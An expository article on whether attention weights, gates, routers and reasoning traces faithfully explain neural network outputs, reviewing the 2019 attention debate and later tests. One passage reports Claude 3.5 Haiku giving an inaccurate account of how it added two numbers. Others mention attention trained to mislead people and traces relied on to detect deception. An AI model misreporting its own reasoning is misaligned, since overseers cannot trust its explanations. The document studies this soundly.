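# Attention Weights, Gates, Expert Routing and Reasoning Traces as Explanations of AI Models

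## Reading a model's working parts as explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train the network by running it on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules by which the trained network labels a film review "negative" or answers a question, and the parameters are just numbers. So anyone who needs to know why a network gave a particular output, such as an engineer looking for a bug or a judge considering a risk score, has to find something in it that a human can read.

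A few parts of a model seem to explain its outputs. Attention weights are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much information a network takes from each position in its input. Gates are learned numbers that multiply a signal to let more or less of it through. Routers choose which of several parallel sub-networks, called experts, process each piece of text. Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Engineers added all four to make outputs more accurate or reduce computation, and training normally doesn't reward them for explaining anything. Such parts can be called performance components.

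Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe a network that scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives 0.01 to a review that calls the film a waste of time. In a heatmap that shades words with higher attention weights darker, "waste" stands out. But Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the score unchanged, so the heatmap doesn't establish that "waste" was largely responsible for the score, a conclusion they call tempting.

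People reach that conclusion by inferring that a part with a large value on a given input drove the output. They reason the same way about a gate that is wide open or an expert that the router picked. A reasoning trace has no such value, so they infer instead that the reason stated in the trace produced the answer.

Many researchers have treated attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues that calls attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to the model, but also reports that researchers dispute whether this is an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) states the rule that a bigger weight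 means a more critical input, then calls this notion of importance abstract and ill-defined.

### What the parts are for

Attention was developed for machine translation. Earlier systems compressed the whole source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a vector for every source word and let the network use a different weighted mixture of them for each word it produced. The score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 17.8 to 26.8. In the same paper, they also used the weights as explanations, plotting them and taking the plots to show which source words counted as more important for each translated word.

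Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) added gates to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, so that the network could learn tasks where the relevant input comes long before the output. Later designs use gate-like parts for both prediction and explanation. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) presents a layer that weights each input variable as a way both to remove noisy inputs that could hurt the forecast and to give insight into which variables matter most.

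Routers save computation by choosing only a handful of experts to run on each input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers with up to thousands of experts this way, so a model can hold far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. They also remarked that the experts tend to specialise by syntax and meaning, and people have interpreted routing in terms of topics and grammar ever since.

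Reasoning traces help with problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the largest models more than doubled their accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems. The paper calls the trace "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but adds in the same sentence that fully explaining the computation remains an open question. Later work has not always repeated this caveat along with the phrase. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, expects traces to be adequately faithful because they "reflect the model's inherent reasoning", and does not mention evidence that they can fail to do so until the next paragraph.

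### The machinery underneath

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of the Llama model. The network turns each token into a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state (*PatchLens* calls it an activation). By the later layers, the hidden state at a word such as "waste" usually also carries information about neighbouring words, so an attention weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone.

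To get attention weights, the network computes a score for every position and passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If e_j is the score at position j, the weight is

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

and the network then forms the weighted sum Σ_j α_j h_j, where h_j is the hidden state at position j. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same weights. So a large weight means large compared with the other positions, and carries no information about whether the scores were high in any absolute sense. The network computes each score partly from the hidden state at that position, but nobody can tell from the weight alone what that hidden state contains or what later layers do with it. Many routers also use softmax, except that they keep the few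 highest-scoring experts and set the rest to zero.

Training adjusts a network to lower a number called the loss. For a translation system, the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the correct next word. Shazeer and colleagues add terms that spread the work evenly over the experts, because otherwise the router sends most of it to the same few. Neither loss has a term that falls when the weights become more informative to a reader. If two settings of the weights give the same loss, the loss does not steer training toward the one that would make the better explanation.

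A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients of the loss to determine which way to adjust each parameter. Researchers also use gradients of the output to measure importance. If a tiny change to the vector for "waste" would change the score a lot, the word gets a high value. Ablation is a cruder method in which you remove or blank something, run the network again, and see how the output changes. Removing one word at a time is called leave-one-out.

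Neither gradients nor ablation gives a definitive measure of a word's importance. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but nobody can change a word very slightly. Ablation can miss a word's contribution when other words have a similar effect. If "waste" is removed from the review, the remark about leaving the theater is still there, so the score might hardly change even if "waste" had contributed to it.

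### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human.

It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If engineers attach a second network to a classifier and train it on explanations that people wrote, it will learn to write similar ones, but nothing ensures that they describe what the classifier did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts another example, from work by Lindsey and colleagues. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by something like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near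 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but the description fails on completeness, one of the four criteria that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful trace, because it leaves out the lookup.

A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. If the review classifier had picked up a quirk of its training data and marked down any review that mentions a number of minutes, a heatmap with "15" and "minutes" in the darkest shade would be faithful, but most people would take it for a malfunction. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Someone who finds a heatmap sensible is comparing it with how a person would judge the review.

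Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is designed to have nothing to do with how the model works. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this situation.

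They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and want an explanation to be faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so somebody can always find an input on which it is wrong, and they think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

"The attention on 'waste' drove the score" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A claim of association is about what occurs together. An interventional claim is about what happens to one thing when someone deliberately changes another. A counterfactual claim is about whether the output for a particular input would have been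 different if that part of the model had been different.

Their worked example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Suppose a pattern in one layer's hidden states predicts refusals well. That supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, since something earlier in the network may cause both the pattern and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the hidden states and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that intervening there affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that they found *the* mechanism or that the effect would hold up against new ways of getting around refusals. If a change to the hidden states would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that had slipped through, that finding applies only to that prompt.

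The same distinctions apply to the film review. Over thousands of reviews, heavy attention on harsh words might be associated with low scores. This association could arise even if the weights had no effect on the scores, because a harsh word may attract attention and separately lower the score through the hidden states. To rule that out, someone has to change the weights, keep the words the same, and look at the scores. But the person reading the heatmap wants a counterfactual about this review's score, and has only one observation with nothing to compare it to.

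Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. An engineer can run the same input through the same network twice, changing only one weight, and compare the results, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and withhold the treatment. Interpreting the difference is harder, because it depends on the replacement value the engineer chose and doesn't establish what the altered part represents in human terms. *PatchLens* distinguishes more broadly between observation, which shows what a model represents, and intervention, which shows what it uses.

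### How common the practice is

For reasoning traces there is a count. Barez and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, collected the 1,000 most recent papers that had "chain-of-thought" or a similar term in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They then sorted them into five levels by how much each one leans on the trace as an explanation:

- L0: the paper makes no claim about interpretability.
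- L1: interpretability comes up only as framing, for instance as an adjective in the abstract.
- L2: the paper presents traces to people as explanations, but its main results don't depend on that.
- L3: some part of the method treats the trace as an account of the model's computation, as when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading it.
- L4: the paper relies on traces for safety, for example to detect deception or to argue that a system is fit to deploy.

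A paper belongs to one of the top two levels, L3 or L4, when at least one of its claims would be false if traces did not reflect the model's computation. This was true of 21.7% of the papers (18.6% at L3 and 3.1% at L4), and another 15.2% were at L2. The monthly figures showed no decline.

The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are serious, at 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots, compared with 3 of 13 in law and finance. A typical medical system might take a chest scan, estimate the chance of lung cancer, and write out the steps that supposedly led to that estimate. Interpretability researchers rely on traces less. Of 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal, 165 did not involve traces and 20 used the trace itself as the means of interpretation.

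The headline figure covers only papers from April 2024 to June 2025, and only their use of reasoning traces, not attention, gates or routing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) had earlier put the share at about 25%, in the July 2025 version of the paper. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the papers, working from excerpts. When the researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's on 80. On ten papers, GPT-4o had chosen L3 or L4 and the human annotator had not, mostly because the paper used traces as part of its method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that they explain anything.

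Ten is a lot because a random hundred should contain only about 22 papers that GPT-4o placed in the top two levels. The true share could be nearer one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers that belonged there. The medical figure is more reliable, since Barez and colleagues ran further automated and manual checks on the papers in high-stakes fields, but it is still only 35 papers.

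## Attention weights in recurrent text classifiers

Most of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output took place in 2019 and concerned small recurrent classifiers, which process a text one word at a time. Transformers, which stack many layers of attention, have since replaced them for most purposes. But the older models have a single layer of attention just before the output, so it is possible to work out by hand what the weights do.

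Jain and Wallace ran most of their experiments on a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, and most of the researchers who answered them kept the same design. It turns a film review into a score in five steps:

1. Each word becomes a vector, usually of 300 numbers, which is the same wherever the word appears.
2. One LSTM processes these vectors from left to right and another from right to left, each carrying along a memory of the words so far. Joining their outputs at position t gives the hidden state h_t, which can therefore hold information from any word in the review.
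3. A small function with learned parameters W, b and v gives each position a score, e_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b). When the input is a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage, the function adds a term for the second text inside the tanh.
4. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights α_t, and the network forms the weighted sum h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t.
5. The output layer multiplies h_α by another learned vector, θ, and squeezes the result into a probability: ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

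A heatmap shows the weights from step 4 over the words from step 1. It leaves out the mixing of words in step 2 and everything the output layer does in step 5, both of which matter.

### Interchangeable weights

The output layer's multiplication can go inside the sum:

θ · h_α = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

The output score of position t, θ · h_t, is the score the network would produce if all the attention were on that position. The network's actual score, before squeezing, is the average of these output scores, weighted by attention. A heatmap shows only the attention weights.

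Suppose a text has two words, and their hidden states have output scores of 2.0 and 2.1. Putting all the attention weight on the first word gives a probability of 0.881, and putting it all on the second gives 0.891. Every other choice of weights gives a probability between those two. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.882, and swapping them gives 0.890, so heatmaps of the two sets of weights would look like opposite explanations of nearly the same prediction. If the output scores were 2.0 and −2.0 instead, moving all the weight from the first word to the second would lower the probability from 0.881 to 0.119 and change the predicted label.

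Different attention weights can also produce the same output when the words' output scores are far apart. If three words score 4, 2 and 0, putting all the weight on the middle word gives an average of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Shuffling the weights at random would often change the output, but a deliberate search would find other weights that preserve it. Long reviews allow a huge number of such combinations because the prediction fixes only one number, while a review of average length in the IMDB film dataset has 179 weights.

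Trained LSTMs do seem to resemble the 2.0 and 2.1 case. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a text's hidden states point in the same direction by averaging the cosine between each state and their mean. On IMDB the average was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for randomly oriented vectors, and on every dataset they tried it was between 0.43 and 0.77. When they trained the same kind of model with a penalty for similar states, the IMDB figure dropped to 0.08 and accuracy fell by only about one point, but shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs much more. So the similarity of the states is probably one reason the weights are interchangeable.

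*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) offers a reason why the hidden states lose information about their words. Training has an objective for the final label but none for individual words, so nothing forces the state at "waste" to keep information about "waste", and every state is free to become a summary of the whole review. This would explain an odd result in Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments on Yelp reviews, where 28.6% of the attention went to punctuation marks, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. The hidden state at a full stop can contain an opinion about the restaurant from elsewhere in the review.

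### Correlations, shuffles and searches

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested this on seven text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on several tasks with paired texts.

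To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB the average was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on just under 70% of pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the average was only about 0.1. Using leave-one-out instead of gradient gave similar results, with 0.30 on IMDB.

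The same comparison gave very different results with a simpler encoder, which passes each word's vector through one small layer separately, so each vector that attention averages contains information about only one word. With this encoder, τ was about 0.65 on IMDB and on the hockey and baseball posts, and 0.81 on a dataset of anemia patients. The simple encoder classified about as well as the LSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

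Some of this difference is built into the arithmetic. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients. With the simple encoder, a word affects only its own hidden state, so its gradient is

α_t (θ · ∂h_t/∂x_t)

where x_t is the word's input vector. The attention weight is a factor in the very number it is supposed to agree with. With an LSTM, a word can affect every hidden state, so its gradient is

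Σ_s α_s (θ · ∂h_s/∂x_t)

and the weight at the word's own position is only one of many that matter. "Waste" might influence the score mainly through the hidden states at "time" and "movie", in which case the heatmap would shade those words and the gradient would pick out "waste". But arithmetic can't be the whole story, because leave-one-out reruns the entire network with the word missing, and there too the simple encoder's correlations were higher by about 0.375 on average.

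Kendall's τ has a weakness in long texts, because it counts a disagreement about the 150th and 151st most important words as heavily as one about the top two. Mohankumar and colleagues consider it misleading for this reason and used Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the large values. For an ordinary LSTM, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB, which suggests much closer agreement than the τ of 0.37 does, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on pairs of questions. Jain and Wallace had conceded that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words only. They also argued that noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, yet those two agreed considerably better than attention agreed with either. So the mismatch is real, but the τ of 0.37 on IMDB probably overstates it for the dark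 words that people look at in a heatmap.

To test the second expectation, they kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For the review that calls the film a waste of time, the median change was 0.006. Every dataset had texts in which one word received a large share of the attention, yet shuffling the weights changed the output little.

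They then searched for adversarial weights, using an optimizer to make each text's weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different positions. For a large share of texts, the search reached a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste".

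The diabetes task, which is to tell from a discharge summary whether a patient has diabetes, was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words, when present, nearly determine the answer. A handful of positions have output scores far from the rest, so the weighted average depends heavily on how much weight those positions get.

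### Zeroing the highest weights

Attention weights might show which hidden states matter to a model's output even if they don't show which words matter. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the claim about hidden states, which is easier to meet. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer. The models predicted star ratings or question topics, with five or ten possible labels. The main model has one attention layer that combines words into sentences and another that combines sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith altered the weights on sentences.

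Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest attention weight to that of removing one picked at random. On Yahoo Answers questions, classified by topic, 8.7% of labels changed only when the top sentence was removed, and 1.3% changed only when the random one was. High attention is therefore some guide to importance, but neither removal changed the label in 89.6% of cases, or in 84% to 88% of cases on the other three datasets. Redundancy is surely part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. The result still surprised Serrano and Smith, because these documents typically had ten sentences or fewer.

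To deal with redundancy, they removed items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight was better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that attended directly to all the words of a document, they often had to remove a very large fraction of the words, including many with tiny weights, before the label changed.

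The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a hidden state that supports the chosen label from one that counts against it. Removing a state that counts against the label makes the model less likely to change it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better as a measure of influence towards any label, but most people who show a heatmap offer it as the reason the model chose its label.

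The encoder again made a large difference. Labels changed much sooner when each hidden state mixed only a word and its close neighbours, and sooner still with no mixing. In the models without mixing, attention was about as good as the gradient or better. These results fit the idea that an LSTM spreads the evidence over many positions, so that the rest can still support the decision when a few are removed. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention noisily predicts importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

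### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace chose alternative attention weights separately for each text. In a trained model, the same scoring function computes the weights from the hidden states of every text. Parameters that gave a high score to the hidden state at "was" in the film review would also change the weights in thousands of other reviews. Jain and Wallace did not find a model that would produce their alternative weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter deny that the alternatives are equally good explanations.

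This is a good argument against treating the "was" heatmap as a rival account of what the model did. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding that the score stayed at 0.01. If the output is the same whichever words get the weight, then it didn't depend on "waste" getting it, whether or not any scoring function could have produced the other weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. For example, a review may contain two damning remarks, either of which would be enough to mark it as negative. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this case and thought that a model should then highlight both remarks. The strength of the objection depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, other accounts are no problem, but the way to test plausibility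 is to ask people, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that for someone who wants to know what produced the output, it matters whether a model can give the same prediction with very different weights, and they wanted a fairer test of this.

#### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter began by training models whose attention weights were always equal. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, with a maximum of 1) barely changed on the two news datasets, going from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. It fell more on IMDB, from 0.902 to 0.879, and on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By this reasoning, results from shuffling the weights on those tasks are not evidence against attention in general, but a heatmap from such a model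 is also of little use as an explanation.

A model may use attention even when its task doesn't require it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested whether a task needs attention separately from whether a trained model uses it. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights lost 0.8 points of accuracy, but a model trained with ordinary attention lost 6.3 points when they made its weights equal after training, and 5.1 when they shuffled them. So the trained classifier's predictions depend partly on the weights, even if most labels stay the same without them.

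Accuracy fell much further on tasks that use pairs of texts. In one, the model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Training with equal weights cut accuracy on this task from 75.7% to about 34%, about the same as guessing. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is crucial in such tasks and that it makes more sense to interpret it there. But the drop is so large because the hypothesis affects the output only through the attention weights on the premise, so a classifier with equal weights can't use the hypothesis at all. Attention is therefore necessary here, but that doesn't make the heatmap accurate. On the same task, Jain and Wallace found correlations of only about 0.4 between attention weights and gradients.

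#### How much do weights vary anyway?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the attention weights were similar each time. On Diabetes, they varied widely between runs for patients without the disease. Very different adversarial weights are less impressive in such a case, since ordinary training produces different weights too. The variation would still be a problem for a hospital, because two equally good models can give different heatmaps for the same patient.

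#### A trained adversary

To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text the loss was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of the difference between their weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. (Researchers have since trained attention for the express purpose of misleading people.)

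A model can be trained to closely imitate another model's predictions while using very different attention weights. On IMDB, one such adversary had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 score was 0.905. The predictions of an adversary with λ set to zero, which only had to imitate, differed by 0.011. On Diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 performed worse, with F1 down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter interpreted their results as some support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but to a much smaller extent than the search on individual texts had suggested. Some later accounts report that they found large changes to be impossible without hurting performance, but the IMDB figures contradict this.

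#### Borrowed weights

Their last test asks whether the weights from a trained LSTM are any use to a different model. They took a simple network that processes each word separately, fixed its attention weights in advance, and trained the rest of it. These are the F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
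| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than equal weights on all four datasets, and better than those the simple network learned itself, so they can't be arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets, even though the adversary had predicted well on two of those. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the attention layer learns something about which words matter during ordinary training, and that adversarial weights lack this information.

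On Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute cases, the adversary did as well as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the high proportion of positive cases and to a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid, which kept its weights closer to the original than on the other datasets. The average divergence was still about 0.58, however. The two models made similar predictions with quite different heatmaps and passed the test equally well, so the test can't be used to choose between their explanations.

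Attention weights can also be useful without being faithful. The simple network's success shows that the LSTM put its weights on informative words, or at least that the weights contained information about the label. It doesn't show that the LSTM's own output depended on those words in proportion to their weights. The IMDB adversary's heatmaps highlighted words that were a poor guide to the label, yet it classified reviews as well as the original model, presumably because its hidden states had gathered the evidence from elsewhere in the review.

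A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), supports that reading. It estimated how much information about the output is carried by the hidden states with the highest attention weight in each text, then by those with the second highest, and so on. For a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, the order by weight closely matched the order by information, with an average correlation of 0.92. With a trained adversary, the correlation fell by less than 0.1 on every dataset. So the original and the adversary could both give their highest weights to informative hidden states while highlighting different words. Wen and colleagues note that their result applies only to hidden states, and that linking it to words would take further analysis. The result also describes a whole test set, so it provides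 little information about any single text.

### Removing words and retraining

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tested whether attention identifies important words, using the same LSTM design and many of the same datasets. They blanked out the 10% of words in each text that had the most attention, trained a new model on the rest, and compared its performance with that of a model trained after blanking out a random 10%. If the words with the most attention are the ones that matter, the first model should do worse. Without retraining, as in ordinary ablation, a model may fail simply because it was not trained on texts with missing words.

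They then recomputed the attention weights with the new model and blanked out another 10%, repeating this until nothing was left. Recomputing the weights accounts for redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely on "great" alone, and a faithful measure would mark only that word. Once "great" is blanked out, the next model has to use "liked", and a faithful measure should then mark "liked".

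The score for each measure is the area between its performance curve and the curve for random removal, as a percentage of the largest area possible. Zero means no better than random. For the LSTM, five of the eight datasets gave these results:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
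| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Premise and hypothesis | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |

"Gradient" here is the overall size of the gradient at a position. "Input times gradient" keeps only the part that belongs to the word at that position. "Integrated gradient" averages the gradient over 50 steps between a blank input and the real one. Attention was among the best measures on every dataset except SST, though on Anemia it was only just distinguishable from random removal.

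These results weaken the case against attention based on correlations. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure was closest to input times gradient, apart from its sign. On IMDB, input times gradient and attention scored almost the same, although the earlier experiments had found a correlation of only 0.37 between attention and gradients. Two rankings can evidently disagree a good deal and still be about equally good at finding words that a classifier needs. On the premise and hypothesis pairs, attention did well and input times gradient did worse than chance, so their disagreement there should not count against attention.

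Some of attention's lead may come from the test. Madsen and colleagues computed the gradient measures for the correct label, which can leak that label to the next model. If "bad" counts as important only in negative reviews, the test blanks it out in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, so the next model can learn that "bad" means a positive review. Attention weights don't depend on which label is being explained, so they should leak the label less.

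The more serious limit is that every round trains a new model. Madsen and colleagues say their method evaluates an architecture on a task and can't evaluate a particular trained model, let alone one heatmap. This also helps reconcile the two sides of the 2019 dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that attention weights are not arbitrary, and over a whole dataset the weights do tend to fall on informative words. But the weights on one review don't establish why it got its score, as Jain and Wallace correctly argued, because on many texts very different weights would have produced the same score.

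People still offer attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, and it presents the model's attention over the sentences of the case as a useful explanation. It cites both sides of the dispute and also checks whether the predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are removed. This check supports the claim better than the weights alone, since it tests the text and not just the hidden states. But removing any sentence might change a prediction, so the results need to be compared with the effect of removing other sentences, a comparison like the one Serrano and Smith made.

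## Attention weights in transformers

A transformer has no LSTM to carry information from word to word. Attention does that job itself, in layer after layer, and each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. At every position, a head multiplies the hidden state x by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value vector v. The weight that position i gives to position j in one head is

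α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The layer then updates the hidden state at i by summing over all positions j and all heads h:

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j α_ij v_j

Each head has its own q, k, v and α. (Here v includes a last multiplication by the head's output matrix. Textbooks usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply once, which gives the same sum.)

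The recurrent classifier computed an average of 179 attention weights per film review. BERT-base, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, computes about 2.4 million for a text of 128 tokens, because each head computes separate weights from every position to all positions. Showing them in a single heatmap requires picking one head or averaging over many.

The standalone x_i in the second formula is the residual path, which carries whatever is already at position i to the next layer, and attention only adds to what is there. A feed-forward network then revises each position separately. The attention weights include neither the residual path nor the feed-forward network.

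### Weights and vector lengths

Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first word's value vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 5, the first adds a vector of length 0.06 to the sum and the second adds one of length 0.5. The second word therefore contributes about eight times as much as the first, even though its weight is only a sixth as large.

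Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of value vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found very heavy attention on the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph in BERT's input. But the separator contributed little, because its value vectors were short, and they were shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Value vectors were also longer for rare words than for common ones (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights hardly depended on frequency. A heatmap of the weights therefore doesn't show how BERT plays down common words like "the".

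Correcting for vector length usually makes only a modest difference for ordinary words. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and outside the markers and punctuation they were almost unrelated to the weights. Length also doesn't fully determine a vector's effect, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

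### Different weights, identical outputs

The recurrent classifier could easily give the same score with different weights because the score is a single number. This is harder for a transformer head, which has to match many numbers at once. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head can always produce the same output with different weights if the text is long enough, except in extreme cases such as a head with all its weight on one token.

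The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. At one position in one head of BERT, a change to the n attention weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave the head's output unchanged, because the value vectors span at most 64 independent directions. The change must also sum to zero, because the new weights still have to add up to 1. That makes 65 equations in n unknowns, so any text of more than 65 tokens has infinitely many solutions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so scaling the change down enough keeps every weight positive. Since the head's output is identical, so is everything the model computes afterwards.

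Brunner and colleagues then subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. Effective and raw attention are the same in texts of up to 64 tokens, but differ more as texts get longer. The peak in attention to the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappears, which fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there. Some effective weights can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that keeps them positive and summing to 1.

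In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) responded by asking, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had in the 2019 dispute, whether the model could have produced the alternative attention weights. An attention head computes its scores from queries and keys with 64 entries each, which limits the tables of scores it can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each film review in a sample, and every set required a table of scores that the head could not produce. However, random alternatives are easy to rule out, and the researchers still concluded that attention weights are not always unique.

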